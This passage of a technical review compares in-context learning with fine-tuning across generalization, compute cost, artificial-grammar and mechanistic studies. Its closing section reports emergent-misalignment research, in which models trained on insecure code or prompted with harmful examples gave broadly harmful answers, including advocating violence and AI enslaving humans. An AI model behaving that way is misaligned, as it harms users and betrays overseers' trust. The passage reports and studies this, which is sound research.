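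They also found that 50 randomly chosen HANS items were enough to identify a good checkpoint. But that is more than three times as many labelled items as the original training set contained. A fair comparison would also use these extra items for the prompted model, for example to choose the wording of the prompt.

Differences in model size explain why earlier studies could reach the opposite conclusion, that prompting is more robust. The largest prompted model beat the smallest fine-tuned ones by 7 to 11 points on HANS, but the difference largely disappears or reverses when the models are the same size.

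More training examples helped the larger fine-tuned models on both ordinary items and HANS. With up to 128 examples, the smallest models improved on ordinary items but still did poorly on HANS, as one would expect if they were learning a shortcut. More examples in the prompt did not reliably help, though the researchers could test only up to 32.

The results varied widely between runs. When prompted with examples from MNLI, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on HANS, but its best result was 72.3%, and only 4 of 10 runs generalized well. The fine-tuned models' results also varied with the choice of examples, and some changed sharply partway through training. A comparison based on one set of examples could therefore have favoured either method.

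The paraphrase results provide little evidence about either method. Always giving the more common answer would score 63.2% on QQP. Only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better, and the largest prompted model averaged 42.0%.

The inference results extend beyond OPT. With Pythia models, fine-tuning on RTE beat in-context learning on HANS by 8 points at 6.9 billion weights and by 6 points at 12 billion, even when checkpoints were chosen by their performance on ordinary items. In 2026, Ghosh and colleagues also found that fine-tuning generalized better out of distribution on MNLI, with models including newer ones such as Qwen 2.5.

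### Hidden patterns

Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, reached the opposite conclusion on tasks that contain a pattern nobody points out to the model. For example, the model might have to calculate

$$(6-1) + (6-6)\times(-10+1+2+13).$$

The second bracket is always zero, so a model that detects this pattern can answer 5 without evaluating the last bracket. The other tasks involve predicting a program's output, evaluating logical expressions and deciding whether two cities are connected.

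The researchers tested seven models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. These are the results for Qwen1.5-7B:

| Task | No examples | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 78.0% | 89.3% | 67.9% |
| Program output | 57.6% | 72.0% | 86.8% |
| Connected cities | 48.0% | 78.8% | 98.0% |
| Logical expressions | 71.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |

Prompting did better than fine-tuning in all seven models on every task except arithmetic. In arithmetic, fine-tuning led by 21 to 40 points in four of the seven models, one of which was not a Qwen model, although Yin and colleagues describe its advantage as slight and limited to the Qwen models.

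Fine-tuning used 1,600 examples, while the prompt contained at most 32. But the model trained on each example only once, in 200 updates. Yin and colleagues argue that more training would not have helped, because one model's accuracy levelled off after about 100 updates. This is weak evidence, since the learning rate was falling throughout that period and they did not try a second epoch. In one case, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on program output from 16.6% to 2.0%, which suggests a problem with the training rather than just a failure to learn the pattern.

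Some scores may also reflect trouble with the answer format. Three models scored about 20% on the cities task without examples, although the only possible answers are "True" and "False". A model that guessed between the two would probably do much better, so the examples may help partly by showing the model how to answer.

Yin and colleagues' test also rewards shortcuts, which HANS was designed to penalize. In the examples printed in their paper, the question is always whether city A is connected to city Z, and the answer is "True" only when Z appears in the list of connections, so a model can learn to look for Z without tracing a route. Prompted models may have been better than fine-tuned ones at finding this shortcut, which would hurt them on items where the pattern doesn't hold. The researchers tested for this with items that lacked the pattern, and they report that prompting also did better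 than fine-tuning on those.

Their explanation is that prompting changes which parts of the network the model uses. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, five of the six attention heads that mattered most for arithmetic were different after prompting, compared with two after prompts without a hidden pattern and one after fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning can change what a head computes without changing how much the head matters, so the count could miss much of fine-tuning's effect. The researchers also did not examine the models in which fine-tuning did much better on arithmetic.

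### Prompts with thousands of examples

Longer context windows later removed the limit that had kept Mosbach and colleagues to 16 examples. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts with up to 2,000 examples. Most of its tasks also had many more labels. For example, one task used 77 reasons for contacting a bank, and another used 151 kinds of request to a digital assistant.

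Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a version of Llama 2 7B with an 80,000-token context window by an average of 36.8 points across five tasks. With few examples, prompting generally did better than fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. On most tasks, the adapters still did worse when trained on more examples than the prompt contained. Full fine-tuning gave the best results on most tasks, but only with far more examples than fit in the prompt. On the task with 151 labels, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples.

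Short training probably does not explain these results, because Bertsch and colleagues report the fine-tuned models' accuracy at convergence, when further training no longer helps. But the two methods produced their answers differently. The prompted model chose among the labels as text, so it could use the meaning of a label such as "lost or stolen card". The fine-tuned model had a new output layer with one score for each label. The researchers initialized this layer using the first token of each label ("lost" in this case), but the model had to learn most of the rest from examples.

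This difference matters more when there are many labels. Sixteen examples can cover at most 16 of the 77 banking labels, and a model with a new output layer has little information about the others. Mosbach and colleagues used only two labels and kept the model's original output layer. The two studies therefore contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest.

Another version of the prompting method searched the training set for examples similar to each test item. On the banking task, this raised accuracy by 51.5 points over choosing examples at random when the prompt held one example, but by only 4.9 points when it held 1,500. Randomly chosen examples give a fairer comparison with fine-tuning on the same number of examples, because the search can choose from the full training set of about 10,000.

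To test how the model uses a long prompt, Bertsch and colleagues also restricted attention so that each example could draw only on nearby examples and the first ones in the prompt, while the test item could still draw on all of them. With blocks of 50 examples, accuracy on the banking task reached 95% of its level with unrestricted attention. The model seems to benefit mainly from finding relevant examples when it answers, rather than from combining all of them into a general rule. This resembles the exemplar-based learning that Chan and colleagues found in small transformers.

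Grouping examples by label made the results much worse, lowering accuracy by 25.7 points with 1,169 examples of requests to the digital assistant. Russin and colleagues had found that grouping helped in-context learning, but they used a different task and had trained their transformers on grouped examples.

Bertsch and colleagues also gave up to 3,000 examples to two much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The models' accuracy stopped improving fairly early, and some of the gain came from learning which labels were allowed. The researchers did not fine-tune these models, so the results show only that stronger models have less room to improve on simple classification.

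### How many queries repay the cost of training

If training takes $F$ operations, a prompted query takes $c_p$ and a query to the fine-tuned model takes $c_f$, the total costs are equal after

$$n = \frac{F}{c_p - c_f}$$

queries.

Liu and colleagues' figures allow a worked example. A typical test question with its possible answers has 103 tokens, and a typical prompt adds 41 examples of 98 tokens each, for a total of 4,121. T0 reads each token with only half of its weights, so the usual estimates are halved for this model. Training on 1,000 batches of eight examples then takes

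$$F = 3 \times 11\times10^9 \times 8{,}000 \times 103 \approx 2.7\times10^{16}$$

operations. The break-even point depends greatly on what the prompted model is:

| Prompted model | Operations per prompted query | Operations per T-Few query | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | $1.4\times10^{15}$ | $1.1\times10^{12}$ | 19 queries |
| Model of the same size and type as T0 | $4.5\times10^{13}$ | $1.1\times10^{12}$ | about 615 queries |
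| GPT-3 with the prompt's keys and values stored | $3.6\times10^{13}$ | $1.1\times10^{12}$ | about 780 queries |

The low figure for GPT-3 is mostly due to its size. The second row better isolates the effect of the method, and it is consistent with the earlier estimate that one epoch of fine-tuning takes as much compute as three in-context queries. T-Few goes through its 41 examples about 195 times, which would equal about 585 queries. The slightly longer training examples account for the remaining difference between this estimate and the second row.

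Storing the prompt's keys and values changes the calculation even more. If two models of the same size both read only the new question, this estimate gives them the same compute per query, so fine-tuning would never make up for the compute used in training. But the prompted model still has to attend to the stored examples. Liu and colleagues treat the compute this takes as small, which is reasonable for 41 examples but not for thousands. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) points out that the compute needed to read a prompt grows with the square of its length, whereas the compute needed for fine-tuning grows in proportion to the amount of data.

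Bertsch and colleagues therefore suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 when each answer must use little compute. One thousand banking examples, at an average of 27.4 tokens each, would add about 27,400 tokens to the context. They also note that running several specialized models can take more resources than running one general model with different prompts. T-Few avoids part of this problem because one copy of T0 can use different vectors for different questions in the same batch.

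The number of operations is only a rough guide to price. Liu and colleagues reported that training on one task took half an hour on a single processor and cost about $2 in 2022, so for many uses the cost of labelling the examples may matter more.

### Training with examples in the prompt

The methods can also work together. In in-context fine-tuning, the model trains on questions that have other solved examples in front of them. The training maximizes

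$$\log p_\theta(y_* \mid C, x_*),$$

where $x_*$ is the new input, $y_*$ is its correct output and $C$ is a set of labelled examples. The aim is for the model to learn the task in its weights while remaining able to use new examples in its prompt. According to Bertsch and colleagues, Min and colleagues (2022) found that a model trained this way on many tasks could learn new ones from its prompt, and sometimes did better than a model fine-tuned directly on the new task.

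Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) show in *Contrast Matters* that the choice of examples in $C$ largely determines whether this works. They trained four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to translate from English into four languages. They also tested the method on database queries and on turning requests in three languages into structured commands. In the translation tests, each prompt held five examples, which ranged from unrelated to nearly identical to the new input.

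Ordinary fine-tuning made the models worse at using closely related examples in the prompt. Models trained with random examples in the prompt learned the task in their weights, but they gained almost nothing from a closely related example at test time and did even worse with such examples than ordinarily fine-tuned models. The random examples rarely helped to predict the answer during training, so training did little to teach the models to use them.

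Translation models trained with the most similar examples made good use of related examples but did worse when the prompt contained no related ones. They also became more likely to copy an output from the prompt regardless of whether its input matched the new one. The weakness did not appear with database queries, probably because there were so few labelled examples to choose from that even the most similar ones were often unrelated.

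Malu and colleagues address this by mixing random and similar examples. A fraction $1-p$ of the training prompts contain random examples, $p/2$ contain the most similar ones, and the remaining $p/2$ contain one similar example among random ones. The model then has to learn when an example is relevant. This method was among the best at every level of similarity, which fits Chan and colleagues' finding that transformers learn to use their prompts as their training tasks require.

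The results for the most similar examples may exaggerate the benefit. In this condition, one of four tested, the prompt included a paraphrase of the new input with the correct output, so the model could succeed by copying. Training with the mixed method also included some prompts of this kind, which prepared the model better for this test than training on random or similar examples did.

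## Learning an artificial grammar, and whether the two methods share biases

Scores on language benchmarks depend partly on what a model already knew, including the meaning of the labels and sometimes the test items. To remove this influence, Ghosh and colleagues taught models an invented language of digits with a grammar but no meaning. Most models learned the grammar better from fine-tuning than from their prompts, but fine-tuning had no advantage once the researchers changed some of the rules. The comparison is also relevant to an older dispute about whether in-context learning is a kind of training that happens inside the network as it reads the prompt.

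### A grammar with 34 billion strings

Ghosh and colleagues set three requirements for a fair test. The task needs a precise definition, so that a program can check whether a string is valid and the researchers can control how far the test departs from the training data. Both methods must use the same strings, and each method must have its own best settings. The score must mean the same thing under both methods. They argue that Mosbach and colleagues' benchmark comparison fails the third requirement. This criticism seems harsh, because that comparison ranked "Yes" against "No" within each method, much as Ghosh and colleagues' test ranks valid strings against invalid ones.

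Their main grammar starts from the symbol A19 and replaces symbols until only digits remain. Each symbol has two possible replacements, which are equally likely:

| Symbol | One replacement | The other |
|---|---|---|
| A19 | A18 A16 | A16 A18 A17 |
| A18 | A15 A14 A13 | A14 A15 A13 |
| A17 | A14 A13 A15 | A13 A14 A15 |
| A16 | A14 A15 | A15 A14 |
| A15 | A11 A12 A10 | A12 A10 A11 |
| A14 | A11 A10 A12 | A10 A11 A12 |
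| A13 | A10 A12 A11 | A12 A11 A10 |
| A12 | 987 | 87 |
| A11 | 65 | 645 |
| A10 | 31 | 123 |

This is one possible derivation, with spaces and brackets added for readability:

$$\begin{aligned}
A19 &\to A18\;\,A16\\
&\to A15\;\,A14\;\,A13\;\,A14\;\,A15\\
&\to (A11\,A12\,A10)\,(A11\,A10\,A12)\,(A10\,A12\,A11)\,(A10\,A11\,A12)\,(A12\,A10\,A11)\\
&\to 658731\;\;645123987\;\;318765\;\;1236587\;\;98731645
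\end{aligned}$$

The derivation involves 23 choices, so the string has a probability of $0.5^{23}$, or about one in 8.4 million. The grammar can produce about 34 billion different strings, so memorizing the training strings would hardly help with new ones.

The researchers tested 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. They gave each model between 1 and 1,024 strings, without instructions, and tested it on 1,024 new ones. For fine-tuning, they used the best of 50 epochs. For prompting, they listed the strings with a separator between them. They also tried repeating the examples up to 16 times, but this made the results worse.

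### Telling valid strings from altered ones

The loss on valid strings can fall substantially before a model learns the grammar. If each digit is one token, a model that had learned only that the strings use the digits 1 to 9 would have a loss of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ per digit, while one that had learned the whole grammar would reach about 0.4. A loss of 2.2 might be a large improvement on the pretrained model, but a model at that level could not distinguish valid strings from scrambled ones. In the experiments, the loss also fell on invalid strings that closely resembled valid ones.

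Losses are also not comparable between the two methods, since their weights and prompts differ. Ghosh and colleagues therefore used a discriminative test, which measures how well the loss separates valid strings from invalid ones. They made the invalid strings by adding, deleting or replacing a single digit, such as deleting the 2 from 123. Some edits leave a valid string, as when deleting the 4 from 645 gives 65, so they ran a parser on the altered strings to make sure none was still in the language.

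The score is the area under the curve (AUC). If $s$ is a random valid string, $s'$ a random altered one and $\ell$ the loss, then

$$\text{AUC} = P\bigl(\ell(s) < \ell(s')\bigr).$$

An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Suppose three valid strings have losses of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4, and three altered ones have losses of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.6. The valid string has the lower loss in eight of the nine pairs of a valid and an altered string, so the AUC is 0.89. If another method gave losses 0.5 higher on all six strings, its AUC would also be 0.89.

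The test is strict because one wrong digit barely changes the average loss. If a wrong digit in a 50-digit string raises the loss at that point by 5, the average over the string rises by only 0.1. Ghosh and colleagues claim that biases specific to a model or method cancel out, but only biases that affect all strings equally do. If a model already favours sequences such as 123 because it has been trained on so much counting, that preference will still affect its score.

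### Fine-tuning ahead on the same grammar

Every fine-tuned model eventually scored above 0.99, usually with about 512 strings. Prompted models varied much more. These are the average scores by family:

| Family | Fine-tuned, 1 to 1,024 strings | Prompted, up to 32 strings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| OPT | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
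| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The two columns cover different numbers of strings, so the gap between them does not measure the advantage of fine-tuning. With equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning in most models, and its lead grew with more strings. In-context learning came close to fine-tuning in Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B.

A short context window explains only some of the difference. At about 50 tokens per string, Llama 2 can fit roughly 80 strings in its prompt and OPT about 40. But Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which accept 128,000 tokens, stopped improving well before their prompts reached that limit. When learning from the prompt, newer or larger models were not always better. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than Llama 2 7B, and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral did worse than the 7-billion-parameter one.

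The researchers also wrote the same grammar in digits, in letters and in tokens that models had barely seen in pretraining. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B worked well with all three, but in-context learning varied and did worst with the rare tokens. This supports Lampinen and colleagues' suggestion that nonsense words put in-context learning at a disadvantage. Fine-tuning also did better than in-context learning on a second grammar, in which a symbol in the middle of the string determines the last symbol.

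### A tie when the rules change

The out-of-distribution test had models learn the original language and then judge strings from five altered versions. The version closest to the original changed one rule, so that 123 became 132. The next also changed 65 to 56, and so on up to five changed rules. In-context learning and fine-tuning scored about the same on all five, and neither did well beyond the closest version.

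This tie is weak evidence that the methods generalize equally well. Nothing in the training strings indicates that 132 will become valid, so a model that learned the original grammar perfectly would reject it. In HANS, the test for reliance on shared words, the correct rule stays the same, so a model that has learned it can succeed. That difference may explain why fine-tuning was also ahead out of distribution on language inference.

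Ghosh and colleagues then compared the two methods' losses on the same test strings. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They conclude that the methods have similar inductive biases when the language is partly learned and different ones later.

With few examples, the two methods could also correlate because both remain close to the pretrained model they share, even if they learn in different ways. With many examples, the losses on valid strings may become more alike, so small random differences would affect the correlation more. Two perfect learners would agree completely, so the later divergence must come from remaining errors in at least one method.

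The grammar task also doesn't test most of the abilities on which the two methods differ when learning facts. Its strings of digits state no facts, so a model has nothing to infer from them. Both the test and the training loss measure how much probability the model gives to strings of this kind. Fine-tuning can therefore do better here and still fail at reversals. Ghosh and colleagues tested only context-free grammars and models without instruction training, and they did not search extensively for the best learning rates.

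### Attention as a step of gradient descent

If in-context learning and fine-tuning learned in the same way, their biases should match more closely than they do. Several researchers have argued that the two methods are closely related, because attention can carry out gradient descent on the examples in a prompt.

Suppose that a small linear model predicts $y$ as $Wx$, starting from $W = W_0$. One gradient step on $N$ examples, using half the mean squared error as the loss, changes its prediction for a new input $x$ to

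$$W_0x + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - W_0x_i)\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

Each example contributes its error, $y_i - W_0x_i$, in proportion to the match between $x_i$ and $x$. An attention layer can compute the same sum by using $x$ as the query, the inputs $x_i$ as keys and the errors as values. This version leaves out softmax, which standard attention uses to turn the matches into positive weights that add up to 1.

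With the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, $W_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.4$, gradient descent changes $W$ to 2, which predicts 6 for $x = 3$. Attention computes the same answer as $0.2\times(2\times3 + 4\times6) = 6$. The transformer's weights stay fixed, and the small model that "learns" exists only in the activations.

Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) and Akyürek and colleagues (2022) constructed transformers that work this way. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) cites evidence that transformers trained on random linear regression problems learn to do the same. Damai Dai and colleagues (2023), not the group that studied the knowing–using gap, made the stronger claim that when an ordinary language model reads examples in a prompt, this amounts to fine-tuning the model itself.

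### Objections from real language models

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that what a transformer can do in principle is poor evidence of what a pretrained language model does. The regression transformers were trained on sequences of examples from the task they were later tested on, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would also require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, but the real matrices are far less sparse.

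In-context learning and fine-tuning also differ in how much the order of examples matters. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages the gradients, so order has no effect, but language models do respond to the order of examples in their prompts. In-context learning therefore can't exactly match batch gradient descent, though it could still approximate it. Training on one example or a few at a time makes order matter somewhat, but in LLaMA 7B it still mattered much less than with prompting.

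Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most likely next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning on the same one to eight examples. The two lists overlapped less than lists from two orderings of the same prompt. However, models fine-tuned with different learning rates or training times also overlapped little with each other, so a small overlap alone does not show a different kind of learning. The fine-tuning may also have worked poorly, since eight examples gave only 49% accuracy on a two-label sentiment task. The researchers conclude that the equivalence of the two methods remains an open hypothesis.

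*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) reexamined the evidence for the stronger claim. That evidence came from comparing how the outputs of attention layers change when a model reads examples with how they change when it trains on them. The original measure scaled each output to length 1 before calculating the change, which can make unrelated changes look similar. In one case worked out in the paper, two random, perpendicular changes get a similarity of 0.25 instead of 0.

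Without the scaling, similarity in a trained model was 0.04 to 0.17 on five datasets. Transformers with random weights, which cannot learn from a prompt, scored 0.04 to 0.18. A second measure, based on changes in where the model attends, was higher for the trained model on some datasets (0.31 against 0.05 on one), so the evidence against any relationship is mixed.

Part of the mismatch may come from how information moves through the network. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, but ordinary gradient descent also uses information from later layers to change a layer. Deutch and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent in which each layer learns from its own prediction of the next token. This raised average similarity to in-context learning from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention patterns, though both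 remained low.

### Different activations, sometimes the same accuracy

Two models can answer equally well while processing the questions differently. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) compared few-shot prompting with fine-tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. They fine-tuned each model until it was about as accurate as the original was with five examples in its prompt, then grouped questions that produced similar activations.

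Adding five examples to the prompt made the early layers of Llama 3 8B group questions by subject. Agreement between groups and subjects reached 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with less than 0.27 without examples. Fine-tuning mainly changed the later layers, where questions with the same answer letter moved closer together. Agreement between groups and answer letters was about 0.25 after fine-tuning and below 0.05 with prompting.

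The contrast was much smaller in Llama 3 70B, at about 0.45 for fine-tuning and 0.35 to 0.40 for prompting. MMLU supplies five examples for each subject, so prompts on the same subject probably shared much of their text, which may also explain the grouping by subject.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, compared activations in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models when in-context learning and fine-tuning used the same examples. The activations were most alike near the first and last layers and differed most in the middle. To test whether the difference mattered, they trained models to reproduce the activations from in-context learning, then fine-tuned them on the correct answers as usual.

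With four examples from a sentiment dataset, Qwen3 4B scored 85.4% when the examples were in its prompt, 65.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 90.4% after the two-stage training. The prompted activations therefore contain useful information that ordinary fine-tuning does not extract from four labels. But matching activations also gives the model a much more detailed training signal than a label does. The two-stage training did not always help, and accuracy fell from 31.8% to 27.9% on news articles from a different source than the training examples.

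### Counting the gain in bits

*When Thoughts Become Memory*, an October 2026 preprint, compares the two methods without assuming that they work the same way. It also describes the link between them more exactly: attention to a prompt is equivalent to a weight update whose step sizes change with every question, while fine-tuning makes one update for all questions.

The preprint measures how many bits the new information saves when the model predicts an answer. An answer with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so raising its probability from 1/8 to 1/2 saves two. For either method, the average gain is

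$$\text{gain} = \text{information stored} + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}.$$

For example, suppose an object is equally likely to be a "hib" or a "fep". Before the model gets any information, it spreads its probability evenly over eight words, including these two. The data show which label is right.

- Information stored is how much the prompt's internal representation, or the new weights, would reveal about the answer to an ideal reader. If it settles the choice between the two labels, this is 1 bit.
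- Prior repair is what the model could gain just by learning that the answer is always "hib" or "fep". The right label would go from a probability of 1/8 to 1/2, which is worth 2 bits.
- Decoding loss is what the model loses by making imperfect use of what it has stored. If it gives the right label a probability of 0.8 instead of 1, it loses $-\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.32$ bits.

The gain is $1 + 2 - 0.32 = 2.68$ bits, the same as the direct calculation, $\log_2(0.8/0.125)$. Prior repair can explain why examples with random labels sometimes help, since the examples still show which labels are allowed. It can also lower the loss without the model having learned a grammar.

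Suppose a fine-tuned model gives each label a probability of 1/2. Its total gain is 2 bits, but that figure alone doesn't show why. The weights may not contain the fact, so they store 0 bits about the answer, or they may store the full bit while the model fails to use it, which gives a decoding loss of 1. The reversal curse would count as a decoding loss if the model can still recall the fact in the original direction.

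### What the preprint's tests establish

The equation also gives an upper limit for each method. In-context learning cannot gain more than the information in its window plus the prior repair, and fine-tuning cannot store more bits than its trainable weights can hold. If one method's measured gain exceeds the other's limit, the first method must be better on average. In 64 comparisons on a transformer with 104,194 weights, this rule correctly identified the better method in 25 and was inconclusive in the other 39.

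The transformer had learned to solve linear regression problems from its prompt. When all the examples fit in the context window, in-context learning outperformed fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per query. When the window held only eight examples, fine-tuning overtook in-context learning once there were 128 training examples, and with a window of 16 it needed 256 training examples to do so.

These results check that the limits work when the researchers designed the data and could calculate every term. They do not test the equation itself, which follows from the definitions and would hold whichever method won. For ordinary text, nobody knows the true probabilities needed to calculate the terms. The storage limit is also far too high to decide most practical cases, since a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has room for 112 billion bits. In the small transformer, the researchers could prove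 that prompting was better only when they compared it with adapters that stored a few bits.

The preprint offers a different test for cases where the terms are unknown. It compares the two methods' losses on new questions and stops when the evidence that one is better is strong enough. With GPT-2, this test picked the better method in 61,948 of 64,000 runs and the worse one in 4, and was inconclusive in the rest. The test shows which method predicts better on a given task, but not whether the difference comes from storage, decoding or prior repair. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the preprint did not make this comparison on any larger language model.

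## Changes in behaviour from examples in the prompt and from training

Examples in a prompt or a training set can also change how a model behaves, such as how politely it answers or how reckless its advice is. Three examples in the prompt are enough to make a pretrained model act much like a trained assistant. Training on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model's answers harmful on unrelated subjects too, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It is less clear whether the same examples would have this effect in a prompt.

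### A few examples in place of assistant training

A base model has only been pretrained to continue text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on sample conversations, and usually then training it on people's preferences between answers. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured the effect of this training by comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions one token at a time. The two versions made nearly the same predictions at most positions, and differed mainly in style, such as opening phrases and safety warnings.

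This comparison probably understates the effect of training. The fine-tuned model wrote each answer, and the researchers then checked what the base model would have predicted at every point in it. The base model therefore had the start of a good answer in its context, which already showed what kind of text should follow.

The prompting method URIAL puts a short instruction and three fixed example answers before every question. On its developers' own test, base models prompted this way matched or beat some fine-tuned versions.

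Hao Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on established benchmarks in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* URIAL did worse than the developers' fine-tuned versions of the same base models, especially when the base model was more capable. Adding well-chosen examples reduced the gap but did not close it. The two approaches used very different amounts of data, because the developers had trained on much more than a handful of examples.

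The researchers also compared the methods using equally small sets of examples. The two did about equally well on the first question of a conversation, but fine-tuning did better on a follow-up question. One possible reason is that a prompted model has to distinguish the current conversation from the examples in its context, while a fine-tuned model's context contains only the conversation.

### From insecure code to harmful answers

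Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment pointing it out. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming requests. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of these answers recommended violence or claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

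The researchers used three controls. In one, they trained a model on secure code in the same way. In another, they trained a model to comply with harmful requests. The third used the same insecure code, but the user asked for it openly, for example to teach a class about security. None of the three produced similar broad misalignment.

The third control shows that the code alone isn't enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalizes from the intent the answers imply, since giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user looks malicious. A referee proposed a simpler reading in the journal's peer-review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. On this reading, the stated purpose may act as a strong, harmless cue that keeps the trained behaviour from spreading, without the model inferring anything about intent.

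The effect also appeared without code, when Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences that GPT-4o itself had written under an instruction to be evil. The instruction was not in the training data, which makes this a form of context distillation. The trained model gave some harmful answers, mostly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Similarly, the models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers more often when asked to answer in the form of Python code.

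Larger models were more affected. GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers about 50% of the time, while smaller models such as GPT-4o mini showed almost no effect. The effect doesn't require assistant training, because a base model trained on insecure code also gave harmful answers. However, the researchers could only test the base model with questions embedded in a programming task, where harmful answers are hard to distinguish from more insecure code.

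These rates also depend on how researchers measure them. According to Betley and colleagues' supplement, GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted answers as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that rates change with the questions, the judge and these thresholds. They tested eight models and 13 training sets for eight kinds of harmful behaviour, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could behave very differently. Using a single overall rate to compare prompting with training could miss such differences.

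### The same kind of examples in the prompt

A different referee mentions in the peer-review file that the effect did not appear with in-context learning, but gives no numbers. The prompt almost certainly held less data than the training set, because even at 100 tokens per example, the 6,000 training examples would total 600,000 tokens, several times GPT-4o's context window.

Afonin and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that narrow examples in the prompt did produce broadly harmful answers, so the negative result for insecure code does not hold for all models and examples. Neither result shows how the two methods would compare on the same data.

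### Harm and distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, which is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. To measure resemblance, they used the activations of the model before the harmful training. If $h(x)$ is the activation at the end of prompt $x$ and $\mu$ is the average over the training prompts, the distance is

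$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\bigl(h(x), \mu\bigr).$$

Researchers trained models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They then tested each model on 822 questions that people had asked chatbots, all of which could be answered harmfully. They sorted the questions by distance from the training data, divided them into groups of up to 20, and used a judge model to score the answers for harm. Groups further from the training data tended to have lower average harm scores, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73. Before the harmful training, the correlation was −0.07.

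Averaging over groups makes the relationship look closer than it is for single prompts. If $r$ is the correlation for single prompts, and the remaining variation is independent, then the correlation $R$ for groups of 20 is given by

$$R^2 = \frac{r^2}{r^2 + (1-r^2)/20}.$$

A group correlation of −0.73 would then correspond to about −0.23 for single prompts. This estimate is rough because it assumes a linear relationship, but it suggests that distance predicts which kinds of prompt are risky much better than it predicts the answer to a particular prompt.

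The open-endedness of the prompts could also explain some of the apparent effect of distance. In the three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Insecure code showed no strong relationship of this kind, so open-endedness can't account for all the results.

Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% when Li and colleagues presented the same training content as code instead of advice. This fits their account, because the test questions are closer in form to requests for advice than to programming tasks.

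### Prompted personas

A common explanation of emergent misalignment is that training makes the model take on an evil persona, meaning a consistent character that shows in its answers on every subject. Li and colleagues tested this by giving untrained models such a persona through the prompt. One version used a system prompt, the text that sets a model's instructions before a conversation, to tell the model to be evil. Another kept the usual system prompt and added eight examples of harmful answers. They compared both with models trained on insecure code, using 2,000 unfiltered questions. The table shows the correlation between harm and distance from the insecure-code data:

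| Model | Trained on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | +0.43 |
| Average harm score (0–100) | 27.7 | 49.9 | 17.5 |

All the trained models show the negative trend, while the prompted models show no consistent trend. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a prompted persona. But the average for the evil system prompt combines very different results. Olmo's correlation was about the same with the prompt as after training, and Gemma's was strongly positive.

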